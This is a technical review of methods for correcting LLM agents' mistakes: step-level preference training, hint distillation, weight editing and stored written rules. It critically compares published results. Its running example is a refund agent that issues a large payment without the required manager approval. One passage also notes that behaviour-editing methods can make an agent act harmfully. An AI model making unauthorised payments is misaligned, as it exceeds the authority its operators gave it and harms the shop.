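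ETO's weakness is that it penalizes correct actions in a failed run along with the mistakes. A run's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, so DPO pushes down every action in the failed run with the same weight. Actions that both runs take in the same state cancel out, but actions after the runs diverge do not. In the failed laptop run, a correct entry in the customer's record and a polite closing message would become less likely, along with the payment.

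*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces iterative process refinement (IPR), which tries to find the step where an agent goes wrong. IPR puts the agent at successive points along an expert run and lets it choose the next action. It then completes the task five times after the expert's action and five times after the agent's, and compares the average outcomes. If the agent's action does clearly worse and its run also ends with a lower score, IPR uses the rest of the expert's run from that step as the chosen example and the rest of the agent's run as the rejected one.

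IPR averaged 69.4 over WebShop, a database task and two sets of household tasks, compared with 66.4 for ETO. Its loss combines step-level pairs with ETO's whole-run pairs and an imitation term, which Xiong and colleagues added because DPO ignores the absolute probability of the chosen action. The result is therefore evidence that adding step-level pairs to whole-run pairs helps, but it doesn't show that step-level pairs can replace whole-run pairs. IPR also checks for mistakes only along the expert's path, so if the expert never writes a mistaken note about the refund limit, IPR will never train the agent to recover from one.

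Both papers also report results for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, which was used to train the same starting model on final scores. PPO did slightly better than imitation in WebShop, but on familiar household tasks the score fell to 22.1, from 60.0 after imitation alone. This is the closest either paper comes to a comparison with a full round of reinforcement learning, but such a steep fall suggests unstable training, so it is a poor guide to what a full round can achieve. The two papers report identical PPO scores on the tasks they share, so their results are not independent evidence that PPO fails.

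### Training only on verified critical steps

Critical Step Optimization (CSO) starts from the agent's own failures and keeps only corrections that have worked when tried. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, applied it to CK-Pro-8B, an agent with 8 billion weights that searches the web, reads files and writes code. One round goes as follows:

1. Run the agent on training tasks with known answers and keep the failed runs.
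2. At every step of a failed run, ask a stronger model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) for five alternative actions.
3. Have the same stronger model score the agent's action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. The step is a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative above 0.65.
4. Substitute each high-scoring alternative, let the original agent finish the run by itself, and check the answer.
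5. If the answer is correct, store the alternative as the chosen action and the agent's original action as the rejected one.
6. Train the agent on these pairs with DPO, then collect new failures for the next round.

In the fourth step, the agent has to finish the run itself because a stronger model might succeed despite a poor alternative, or follow a good one with steps the agent can't manage. For the refund agent, the stronger model would suggest asking the manager, and the shop would need a simulated manager to reply. The pair enters the training set only if the agent then waits for the approval and pays correctly.

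Li and colleagues tested the result on GAIA-Text-103, a set of 103 questions that require several steps and tools, and on the 100 search tasks of XBench-DeepSearch. Every method started from the same agent.

| Method | What it trains on | GAIA-Text-103 | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | (no further training) | 35.9% | 23.0 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The agent's own successful runs | 34.9% | 20.0 |
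| ETO | Whole-run pairs | 38.9% | 22.0 |
| Step-wise DPO | Pairs from every step, based on the judge's scores | 38.9% | 25.0 |
| IPR | Step pairs based on final outcomes | 44.6% | 24.0 |
| CSO | Pairs from verified critical steps | 49.5% | 29.0 |

CSO improved the agent by 13.6 points on GAIA, about 14 more questions, while training on whole-run pairs added 3 points. CSO's lead over IPR is less certain. Li and colleagues say CSO beats every other training method by at least 5 points on both tests, but in their results it leads IPR by 4.9 points on GAIA and step-wise DPO by 4.0 on XBench. Each test has about 100 questions, so these leads are only four or five questions each. On the hardest GAIA questions, CSO and IPR tied at 16.7%.

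Training on single steps wasn't enough by itself, since step-wise DPO did no better than ETO on GAIA. Checking the alternatives by execution helped much more. CSO reached 49.5% with 671 verified pairs, compared with 43.6% with 4,126 unverified pairs. When it skipped the judge's scores and verified alternatives at every step, it produced 1,967 pairs and reached 48.5%, so the scores mainly saved work. This fits the poor record of models at finding the faulty step by reading. A judge that is often wrong can still help narrow down which steps to check if a later test removes most of its errors.

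The test can mark a harmless action as wrong by chance. Suppose the agent would succeed in 20% of reruns from some state, whatever it did at that step. If the stronger model proposes five alternatives that are no better than the original action, and all five score high enough to be tried, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds ($1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$), and CSO would then mark the original action as wrong. CSO also requires the original action to score below 0.45, but this helps only to the extent that the judge is reliable. Rerunning the original action as often as the alternatives would be a better control, but the CSO procedure doesn't include it.

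The gap between the methods grew over repeated rounds. On the easiest GAIA questions, ETO improved at first but had fallen below the starting agent by the third round. IPR levelled off at 56.4%, and CSO reached 61.5% in the second round and stayed there in the third. Li and colleagues think ETO declined because it penalizes every step of a failed run equally, which would gradually remove good habits along with bad ones. This is plausible, but they didn't measure which habits the agent lost. Song and colleagues used only one or two rounds in their own main experiments.

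The extra checking added fairly few tokens. Li and colleagues report that building one round of data took about 141 million tokens for step-wise DPO, 168 million for CSO and 212 million for ETO, which needs complete runs from the stronger model. In describing CSO's token use, they mention scoring and verification runs but not the five alternatives that the stronger model writes at every step, so the true figure may be higher. They also leave out IPR, the method that scored closest to CSO on GAIA.

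### Can the agent supply its own corrections?

CSO takes its better actions from a stronger model, which the developer of a leading agent may not have. Li and colleagues also tested a version that took both the better and the rejected actions from the agent itself. The agent trained this way scored 42.7% on GAIA, improving on the starting agent by half as much as the full method did.

Guided Pivotal Optimization (*GPO*; Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) needs no stronger model. It splits a written solution into steps and estimates the chance of success after each one by completing the solution four times. It treats the step that raises this chance most as the critical one, rather than looking for the first mistake. GPO then has the model write new continuations from that step and trains it on them with DPO, PPO or a similar method.

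Yu and colleagues ran each training method with and without GPO, which isolates the effect of step choice better than most experiments do. On MATH, a set of competition problems, adding GPO raised a 7-billion-weight model's score from 82.4% to 86.8% with DPO and from 79.6% to 87.8% with PPO. Restarting from a random step gave only 79.9% with PPO, so nearly all of the PPO gain came from choosing the right step rather than from restarting. GPO made PPO training take about 1.9 times as long and data preparation for DPO about 1.8 times as long.

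These were reasoning problems, not agent tasks. A half-written proof is easy to resume because its text is the whole state, but the state of a half-finished refund also includes the customer, the account and the manager. Like other methods that resample the agent's own choices, GPO has trouble correcting habits. If the agent has a 2% chance of asking the manager, there is less than an 8% chance that it will ask in any of four new attempts.

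### Training on hints

In *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025), people explain each kind of mistake and the agent works out the better action. The agent first runs without hints. The researchers look for recurring mistakes in its failures, describe each kind, and write a short hint for avoiding it. Another language model then finds the steps where each mistake occurs. In one example, the agent listed the institutions behind a research paper but left in duplicates, and the hint reminded it to remove them.

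At each of these steps, the same model plays two roles. As teacher it sees the hint at the end of its context and chooses again. As student it sees the same state, usually with no hint, and an adapter learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, h)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $h$ is the hint, $\theta$ the weights before the update and $\theta'$ the weights after it. The KL divergence measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two agree. This avoids the problem in the DPO table. If the hint raises the teacher's chance of asking the manager to 95%, the loss pulls the student towards 95% and not merely towards a wider gap between asking and paying.

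The procedure closely resembles DAgger, with the hinted model as the expert that answers in the states the student reaches. Unlike DAgger, which trains on all the data collected so far, it trains later rounds only on new corrections, as CSO does.

Alakuijala and colleagues trained a Llama agent with 70 billion weights on ToolQA, which tests answering questions about external databases, and OfficeBench, which tests office work across several applications. The first round of training taught it the tools and general advice, and two more rounds corrected its mistakes. Over the two correction rounds, success without hints rose from 91.8% to 95.7% and then 97.9% on ToolQA, and from 82.8% to 87.3% and then 90.3% on OfficeBench. The same model without this training, given advice for all the tasks in its prompt, reached 88.4% on ToolQA and 81.3% on OfficeBench. The correction rounds needed only 36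 hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench.

The corrections also helped with ToolQA question types that the agent hadn't seen in training, though less consistently. The first correction round raised success on these questions from 79.7% to 85.8%, but the second added only 0.6 points, and results fell in three of the six subject areas. Some of the later hints may have been too specific to apply to new question types. Scores on general coding and mathematics tests did not fall.

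A person who sees that the refund agent wrote down 1,000 dollars instead of 500 can correct the error at its source by adding a hint at that step telling the agent to quote the rule before summarising it. Unlike CSO, however, the method doesn't finish the run to check whether the new action helps. It relies on the person having understood the failure and on the other model having found the right steps. In these experiments the researchers wrote the hints themselves, and they presumably knew the agent well. The experiments also didn't include whole-run preference pairs, so we can't tell from them which approach makes better use of the same failures.

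### What does CSO need, and what has it not been compared with?

CSO is currently the best evidence that training on corrected decisions beats training on whole runs, but three of its requirements limit its use.

The choice of stronger model can matter as much as the choice of training method. On the easiest GAIA questions, CSO reached 61.5% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the alternatives, 56.4% with the open model Qwen3-235B and 53.8% with GPT-4.1. All three beat the starting agent's 46.2%, but the GPT-4.1 result is below the 56.4% that IPR reached on the same questions in the main comparison.

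CSO also needs an environment that can resume from the middle of a run. Li and colleagues had to extend their agent software to allow this, even though their tasks mostly involved reading web pages and files. Agents that send emails or move money would need a simulation.

The last requirement is a reliable way to check the outcome. Li and colleagues could do this because their tasks had known answers. A shop can automatically check whether a large refund had approval, but it may have no such test for whether the agent handled a complaint fairly.

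CSO's two tests also provide little evidence about locality, because both measure the kind of research and tool use that the training aimed to improve.

Li and colleagues compared CSO only with methods that start from the finished CK-Pro-8B, including ETO and IPR, so they did not test full retraining. They could have done so by adding corrected runs to the 47,000 original training examples and repeating the supervised fine-tuning from Qwen3-8B, the model CK-Pro-8B was made from. With the same failures, the same stronger model and a similar budget, that experiment would show whether training on a few hundred chosen decisions works better than retraining on an improved training set.

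## Can a faulty behaviour be edited directly in the weights?

Fine-tuning on corrected decisions changes the weights in many small steps. In model editing, the developer instead picks one or a few weight matrices and directly computes a change intended to replace one response with another. This works moderately well for single facts, and recent methods can apply thousands of such changes to one model. There is much less evidence that it works for decisions, such as when a refund agent should ask a manager.

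### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with a feed-forward block that handles one token position at a time. The first part of the block turns the incoming vector into another vector $k$, and the last matrix, $W$, produces the output $v = Wk$. Geva, Schuster and colleagues described this as a memory in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). The key $k$ represents what the model has recognised in the text so far, and the value $v$ is what the layer returns for it.

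*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROME (rank-one model editing), an editing method based on this idea. To change a fact about a person, ROME runs prompts that mention the person and records the key $k_*$ at the end of the name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. The last step is to find a change $\Delta$ such that $W + \Delta$ maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ and changes the values for other keys as little as possible.

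Let $r = v_* - Wk_*$ be the correction that the output needs for this key, and let $C$ be the average of $kk^\top$ over keys from general text (their uncentred covariance). The average squared disturbance over those keys is $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top)$, so the problem is

$$\min_\Delta \; \mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta k_* = r$$

With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\lambda$, the minimum satisfies $2\Delta C = \lambda k_*^\top$, so $\Delta$ is some column vector times $k_*^\top C^{-1}$. The constraint fixes that column:

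$$\Delta = \frac{r\, k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$\Delta k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\; r$$

The fraction measures how much $k$ overlaps with the edited key. It equals 1 for the edited key itself, and the edit affects every key whose overlap is not 0.

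In a two-dimensional example, $W$ and $C$ are both the identity, and an edit maps the key $(1,0)$ to the value $(0,1)$. The correction is $r = (-1,1)$. The key $(0,1)$ is orthogonal to the edited key, so it still maps to $(0,1)$. The key $(0.6, 0.8)$ has an overlap of 0.6 with the edited key, so its output shifts by $0.6 \times (-1, 1)$, an unintended change from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.4)$.

The key for a 900-dollar laptop refund probably overlaps heavily with the key for a 650-dollar coat refund, which helps because the agent should ask the manager about both. But it may overlap just as heavily with the key for a 450-dollar laptop refund, which the agent should process without asking. Overlap makes an edit generalise but also causes unwanted side effects, so a single edit can separate refunds that need the manager from those that don't only if the layer already represents them differently.

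The matrix $C$ protects keys that are common in general text, but it can make an edit disturb other keys. Suppose keys vary ten times as much along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ as across it. The same edit then barely affects $(0.6, 0.8)$, but it now disturbs $(0,1)$, which it did not affect before. AlphaEdit, a 2025 method by Fang, Jiang and colleagues, projects the update onto the null space of the protected keys, so the edit has no effect on them.

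| Key | Output before the edit | ROME, $C$ = identity | ROME, keys spread along (0.6, 0.8) | Null-space projection protecting (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) | (0.75, 0.25) |

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for an edit, but the same trade-off applies. The method shifts the damage towards situations that are rare in the protected sample. If that sample is general text, those situations could easily include a shop's refund conversations.

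### From one edit to thousands

MEMIT, which Meng's group published in 2023, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. If the columns of $K$ are the new keys and the columns of $R$ the corrections they need, the update to a layer is

$$\Delta = R K^\top (C + K K^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C$ now carries a weight that sets how strongly to protect old keys. New facts and old ones compete in the same sum, so MEMIT no longer guarantees that any single edit succeeds exactly.

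Another approach trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to turn the gradient from an ordinary fine-tuning step into a better weight change. In *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain that such networks tended to fail after about 100 edits because they had learned to edit one fixed model, and each edit changes that model. Their method, RLEdit, trains the network on whole sequences of edits. The reward favours learning the new fact while preserving unrelated answers and recently edited facts, and it penalises large weight changes.

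UltraEdit does without a second network. For each fact, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, take the vector entering the matrix and the gradient $g$, which shows how the output should move. They rescale the gradient using the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the gradients so far,

$$\tilde g = \frac{g - m}{\sigma}$$

and do the same for the incoming vector. The weight change then comes from one regularised least-squares calculation. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, this takes 0.07 seconds per edit, compared with 6.02 for AlphaEdit, according to Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*.

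Ma and colleagues trace the stability of both RLEdit and UltraEdit to this rescaling, which they call lifelong normalization. Successive edits often push the output in a shared direction, and the pushes accumulate. Suppose two edits push the output by $(5, 1)$ and $(6, 0)$, which point almost the same way, and the running mean is $(5, 0)$. Subtracting the mean leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, which are orthogonal and interfere much less. Each further edit improves the estimate of the mean, and the estimate remains valid because the resulting updates are small and change the model slowly.

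This suggests that early edits should help later ones. Ma and colleagues applied the second half of a sequence of edits either after the first half or to a fresh model, and found that it worked better after the first half.

The proof requires the distribution of gradients to drift less and less as edits accumulate. Nobody can observe that distribution directly, but running estimates of it did settle down. The result on interference is for edits whose directions are unrelated to each other, so the proof offers the least reassurance about a shop's corrections, which would mostly concern the same few rules.

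When Ma and colleagues removed normalization from StableEdit, their refinement of UltraEdit, 20,000 edits to a Mistral model had almost no effect. The success rate was 39.1%, the same as for the unedited model, compared with 78.9% for the full method. Ma and colleagues call this a dramatic collapse, but the score had not fallen below the unedited model's. Gu and colleagues did produce a collapse by keeping normalization but freezing its running statistics, which cut UltraEdit's success rate from 84.5% to 1.1%.

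### How often does an edit work outside the usual tests?

Reported results for most editing methods are near-perfect on single facts. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six of these methods on questions the models had got wrong, drawn from three standard question-answering datasets. They made each edit to a fresh copy of the model. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the edits corrected 38.5% of the errors on average, compared with about 96% on the field's usual tests.

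Results for individual methods varied widely around that average. ROME corrected 58.5% and a simple fine-tuning method, FT-M, corrected 61.1%, but GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, corrected only 1.2%. The new questions were only slightly harder than the old ones. On ZsRE, a benchmark long used by editing researchers, changing the test procedure alone lowered average success from 95.6% to 43.8%.

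Yang and colleagues found four practices that inflated the earlier scores:

- Researchers tested an edit with the same bare prompt they had used to make it.
- They supplied the correct words during the answer (teacher forcing). If the answer was "Horacio Coppola" and the model began with "Pablo", the test replaced "Pablo" with "Horacio" before asking for the next word.
- They cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid anything the model added.
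- They gave partial credit for matching tokens.

Controlled tests on Llama-3-8b, with 3,000 questions, show the effect of removing these practices in turn.

| Test procedure (each row keeps the changes above it) | FT-M | ROME | WISE (edits kept in a side memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| Let the model continue from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% |
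| Have a judge model mark the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 10.8% |

The last change did the most damage, at least when the changes were made in this order. Some edited models gave the right name and then kept repeating it. One correctly answered "April 1st" and then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Marking a repeated correct answer as wrong is reasonable for an agent, even though the model has learned the fact, because stopping at the right point is part of the action. A refund agent that writes a correct request to the manager and then makes a payment call has not followed the rule.

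Developers also need to make more than one correction. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in sequence to the same model, ROME retained 0.1% of its corrections on each of the three models they tested, and almost no unrelated answers survived. FT-M retained 40.5% of its corrections on average, but on Llama-3-8b it kept only 0.4% of unrelated answers. GRACE preserved unrelated answers perfectly while getting about 2% of the corrections right. Average success over all the methods was 9.3%. (The paper describes this as the average without FT-M, but its results give that figure only with FT-M included. The others average about 3%.)

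To see when the losses happened, researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20. Success on the first batch fell sharply as later batches were applied, and the later batches were also less successful. This is the retention problem, in which each new correction partly erases the earlier ones.

### Was fine-tuning a bad editor, or badly run?

Researchers had long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline for model editing. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), a paper from much the same group as the Mirage study, Yang, Tang and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's poor results to how researchers ran the training. Researchers usually trained the model on one fact until it learned that fact, then moved to the next and never went back, which Yang and colleagues call depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning that it passes over the whole set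 of examples several times.

The comparison of the two used 1,000 facts from ZsRE. Both updated on one fact at a time, with the other settings held constant. FT-M's success rose from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B, from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B, and from 58.7% to 99.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. AdaLoRA, a low-rank method, rose from 3.8% to 90.5% on Llama. FT-L, however, stayed near zero because it trains only on the last token of the answer.

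The losses under depth-first training fit the explanation well. When Yang and colleagues split the 1,000 facts into five groups, the trained Llama model retained 51% of the first group and 96% of the last. With breadth-first training it retained at least 97% of every group.

Even when the model retained the corrections, its other abilities declined. Llama's average score on five general tests fell from 57.3 before editing to 28.3 with depth-first training and to 39.3 with breadth-first training. Averaging each update over several facts recovered much of the remaining loss.

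The researchers also compared training different weights. The model could learn the new facts when they trained almost any part of any layer, which counts against the idea that an edit must target the one place where the model stores the old fact. The choice of weights did affect the model's performance on reworded questions and its general ability, and the last matrix of the feed-forward block in a later layer was usually a good compromise. They also tried fine-tuning all the weights, but dropped it because it performed poorly and disrupted general abilities. This is some evidence for a local change over a global one, but it isn't a comparison with full retraining because both versions trained only on the new facts.

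The resulting method, LocFT-BF, corrected 99.0% of 3,000 ZsRE facts on Llama-3-8B and left the model's general ability score almost unchanged at 57.0. In the same test, RLEdit reached 66.7%, AlphaEdit 64.5% and UltraEdit 34.9%. LocFT-BF also made 100,000 edits to a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. The edited model answered 99.8% of the edited questions correctly but only 57.6% of reworded ones, and its general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

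LocFT-BF has an advantage over methods for a stream of edits because it trains on every correction many times. When a new correction arrives, Yang and colleagues suggest adding it to the accumulated set and fine-tuning again, much as DAgger trains on all the data collected so far. LocFT-BF therefore avoids forgetting partly by training on the old corrections again. At the reported 0.27 seconds per edit, fine-tuning on 1,000 corrections takes under five minutes.

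Its more serious weakness is that its edits generalise poorly. On COUNTERFACT, a benchmark that tests generality by placing irrelevant text before the prompt, the edited Qwen2.5-7B answered 99.7% of the original prompts correctly but only 11.8% of the altered ones. Yang and colleagues report large improvements from training on varied prompts. Agent developers would certainly need this, because an agent makes nearly every decision after a long stretch of other text.

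### What does two million edits mean?

Gu and colleagues report that UltraEdit supports up to 2 million edits, which they tested on a dataset they built from Wikidata. After about 2 million edits, Llama-3-8B scored 83.5% on the edited facts and 79.1% on reworded versions, compared with about 27% before editing. This is a large advance on this kind of test, where many earlier methods score close to zero after 20,000 edits.

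Gu and colleagues' score for unrelated facts doesn't measure locality, meaning whether the edits left unrelated knowledge alone. They treat a high score as a sign of locality, and the edited model scored 78.1%. But the unedited model scored only 27.2%, and a model whose answers had stayed the same would score 27.2% too. The edits must have changed many of the answers, apparently for the better, perhaps by teaching the model the dataset's short answer format.

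Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they used a judge model only on ZsRE, because it is expensive, and that they did not test the edited models' general abilities after 2 million edits. Success rates on ZsRE were much lower with the judge than with their main measure, at 52.9% rather than 90.1% for Llama and 24.5% rather than 85.3% for Mistral.

Studies also disagree about how much editing harms general ability. Gu and colleagues found almost no loss after 20,000 edits, and Ma and colleagues found UltraEdit largely stable up to 30,000. Yang and colleagues, the LocFT-BF researchers, saw a sharp decline beyond 20,000. Differences in the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues used five language-understanding tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. Yang and colleagues included arithmetic problems and translation, which are more like an agent's work because a single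 mistake can spoil a longer answer.

### Can a decision rule be edited like a fact?

A fact such as the name of someone's husband has a clear subject, a short answer and a limited number of ways to ask for it. ROME and MEMIT need the subject to appear in the prompt, because they take the key from its last token. The decision to pay a 900-dollar refund has no clear subject. It depends on the amount, a limit, and whether a manager has already approved the refund, and these may be thousands of tokens apart. UltraEdit and fine-tuning don't need a subject, so they could at least use a corrected decision as a training example.

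The refund rule also has a threshold, which a rank-one edit handles badly by itself. Suppose the layer's key moves steadily in one direction as the refund rises from 100 to 900 dollars. The edit's effect is proportional to overlap, so the push towards the manager would also change steadily, with no jump at 500 dollars. The edited agent could respect the limit only if other layers supplied the threshold. Earlier layers might already compute something like "above the limit", or later layers might turn the gradual push into a sharp switch.

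A developer might instead edit the fact behind the rule, "refunds above 500 dollars need approval", and hope that the agent acts on it. Results from editing facts give little reason to expect this. WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of real changes to Wikidata, also tests whether a model can combine facts. UltraEdit's edits raised Llama-3-8B's score on the edited facts from 24.9% to 79.6%, but raised its score on the combined questions only from 26.4% to 35.6%. The refund agent could therefore state the limit correctly and still issue a larger refund without approval.

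*Behavior Editing* (2025) targets decisions more directly, by trying to change an agent's ethical choice in a given scenario. Its benchmark, BehaviorBench, draws on theories from moral psychology and arranges scenarios in tiers of increasing complexity and ambiguity. Edits could steer agents to the intended choice in specific scenarios, so editing isn't limited to facts such as names and dates. They could also shift an agent's moral behaviour more broadly, and the same methods can make an agent behave harmfully.

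The broader shift would suit a developer who wants a more cautious agent overall. But an edit meant to stop the refund agent from making unapproved payments could also make it suspicious of customers who want to change their address, which would be a failure of locality. Narrow fine-tuning can have similarly broad effects.

Choosing an action in a described scenario is still much easier than carrying out a refund. None of the experiments above tested an edited agent on a task with several tool calls, where it must recognise the situation in its own context, write a valid call, wait for the reply and continue correctly. A useful test would be to make one edit to the refund agent and run it many times on refunds of 450, 500, 650 and 900 dollars, some with approval already given, and on ordinary address changes. The controls should be agents given the same correction through a small adapter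 or a written note.

Editing looks most promising when the faulty behaviour resembles a fact. If the shop renames its approval tool and the agent keeps using the old name, the correction is to link a recognisable situation to a fixed, short output. But the edited agent must still produce the new name in the middle of a long conversation, and this is where LocFT-BF's low score on COUNTERFACT is most worrying.

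## Can an agent be corrected while its weights stay fixed?

Written advice can correct an agent without changing its weights. It works best when the same situation recurs and someone has supplied the right answer. Agents are much worse at working out good advice from their own failures.

In the usual procedure, a customer, a reviewer or an automatic check gives feedback after a run. A language model reads the run and the feedback and writes a short rule, which the software stores. In a later run, the agent searches the store and ideally finds the rule in time to use it. IBM's version, ALTK-Evolve, extracts candidate rules from logs and keeps those that score well on frequency, impact and confidence. IBM claims that it raised scores on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, by 8.9 points overall and 14.2 on the hardest tasks.

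After the laptop failure, the refund agent might store this:

> WHEN a customer asks for a refund of more than 500 dollars and no manager has approved it, THEN request approval and wait for the approval number before calling the refund tool.

The correction can still fail in four ways.

- **Never retrieved:** the customer asks for "compensation", the agent searches its memory for that word, and the search returns notes about late deliveries.
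- **Ignored:** the agent reads the rule and pays anyway, perhaps because the customer is insistent.
- **Too broad:** the model that wrote the rule left out the amount, so the agent sends every refund to a manager.
- **Out of date:** the shop raises its limit to 1,000 dollars, and the stored rule still has 500.

It is often hard to tell which of these happened, because the error may have entered the memory many conversations before the failure. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected 160 failures from four memory systems that answer questions about long conversation histories. Some systems lost information when they first stored it, some retrieved the wrong entry, and some overwrote a correct entry later. The best automatic method found the faulty operation in 46.25% of cases, even with a full record of how each piece of memory had changed.

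### What happens when the same task comes back?

*Learning on the Job* tests the cycle on the 97 banking tasks of τ-bench. The agent has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents, and a program checks the final state of the database. Each task comes up four times, so a lesson from the first attempt can help with the second.

The experiment compares three versions of the agent. The baseline searches the documents but remembers nothing between attempts. The second version is told only whether each attempt succeeded. The third is also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

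The software restricts what the agent can store. It accepts lessons only after the run has ended, so the agent can't save a confident mistake in the middle of a conversation. If the agent knows only that it failed, it may record what to avoid but may not guess at the right action. After a success, the software lists the actions that changed something, because the agent's last action is often a goodbye or a transfer unrelated to the result. When someone has supplied the correct sequence of actions, the software also shows where the run departed from it, which largely removes the problem of finding the faulty step.

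| Model and feedback | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Solved again on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | 61% |
| Mistral Large, verdict only | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, correct actions supplied | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 of 97 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, correct actions supplied | 39.7% | 62 of 97 | 83% |

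For Mistral Large, the verdict alone raised success to 1.6 times the baseline, and supplied corrections raised it to 2.6 times. These averages include the first attempt, before the agent had any lesson from the task. With corrections, the agent solved 9 tasks on the first attempt, 18 on the second, 16 on the third and 23 on the fourth.

The agent with corrections also solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved. This result is tentative because one success in four attempts was enough to count. The task-by-task results show that the agent solved 13 of the 22 only once and 3 on the first attempt. A second run of the baseline would probably also have solved a few of the 84 by luck.

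Supplied corrections also did little for Mistral Large's reliability. After solving a task, the agent solved it again on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with 61% for the baseline. The correct answer was usually in the store by then, so the agent must often have failed to find or follow it. Sonnet 5 repeated its successes 83% of the time. The corrections showed little sign of causing damage elsewhere. Mistral Large still solved 10 of the 13 tasks that the baseline could solve, and chance could explain the loss of the other three.

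Because the same tasks recur, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the corrections generalize. The simulated customer words things differently each time, but the right actions stay the same, and each corrected rule has to copy them exactly. The experiment included no new kinds of task, and each version of the agent ran only once. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system in the experiment.

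The feedback also contained no errors, but a shop can't expect its own feedback to be that accurate. If the laptop refund got a five-star rating, the agent would store the unapproved payment as a successful action.

The stored rules also helped a different model. When Mistral Large used Sonnet 5's memory without adding to it, its success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, higher than the 24% it reached on its fourth attempt with its own memory. Sonnet 5's rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's memory. A team that changes models could therefore keep its stored rules, at least for tasks like those it has already seen.

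### Can the agent work out the rule itself?

The results are much weaker when the agent has to learn from its own runs and then handle new tasks. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested two 7-billion-weight models, Qwen and Mistral, on eight families of simple text games, such as finding a coin, sorting objects and doing arithmetic. The models learned rules from some games, then played new games from the same families. Ray and Goyal split this process into four abilities and tested where it fails.

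The first is execution, or whether the agent can follow a good rule. It can, as shown by human-written rules of 15 to 38 words, which raised average success from 15.6% to 20.6%. The 95% interval for the gain was 1.9 to 9.4 points.

The second is evidence, meaning the record of a run must show which decision mattered. Rules based on the full sequence of steps scored 3.75 points higher than rules based on short summaries, but still 1.9 points lower than the original prompt with no added rule. Ray and Goyal then gave the model cleaner evidence by trying two actions from the same state, but the resulting rules scored 1.25 points below the original prompt. They also tried GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that do well. This raised the score by 1.25 points, but the interval ran from a loss of 3.1 to a gain of 5.6.

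The third is the update, turning evidence into a usable rule. Ray and Goyal classified 32 of the rules that the models had written:

| Kind of rule | Number |
|---|---|
| A sound strategy that the agent can carry out | 7 |
| Plausible but too vague to change what the agent does | 9 |
| Tied to a detail of one game, such as a particular room | 5 |
| Wrong about the goal or about what causes what | 9 |
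| Impossible to follow as written | 2 |

One faulty rule was to take a coin whenever the south door was open, even if no coin was in sight. A single person did the classification and knew where the rules came from, so the exact counts are uncertain.

The last is selection, which means keeping helpful rules and rejecting harmful ones. In the experiment with two actions from the same state, a rule had to do better than the old prompt on eight practice games. A coin rule passed this test and then reduced success from 5 games in 20 to 1 in 20. Eight games are too few, because a rule that cuts the success rate from 25% to 5% will still match or beat the old prompt about one time in five, if the games are independent.

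These results are compatible with *Learning on the Job*, where the biggest gains came from supplying the correct actions and then repeating the task. When the agent received only a verdict, the gain was 3.9 points. In both studies, the agents were better at using good advice than at coming up with it. Alakuijala and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern, since people wrote the training hints. A stronger model might well write better rules than these small ones did, but Ray and Goyal didn't test that.

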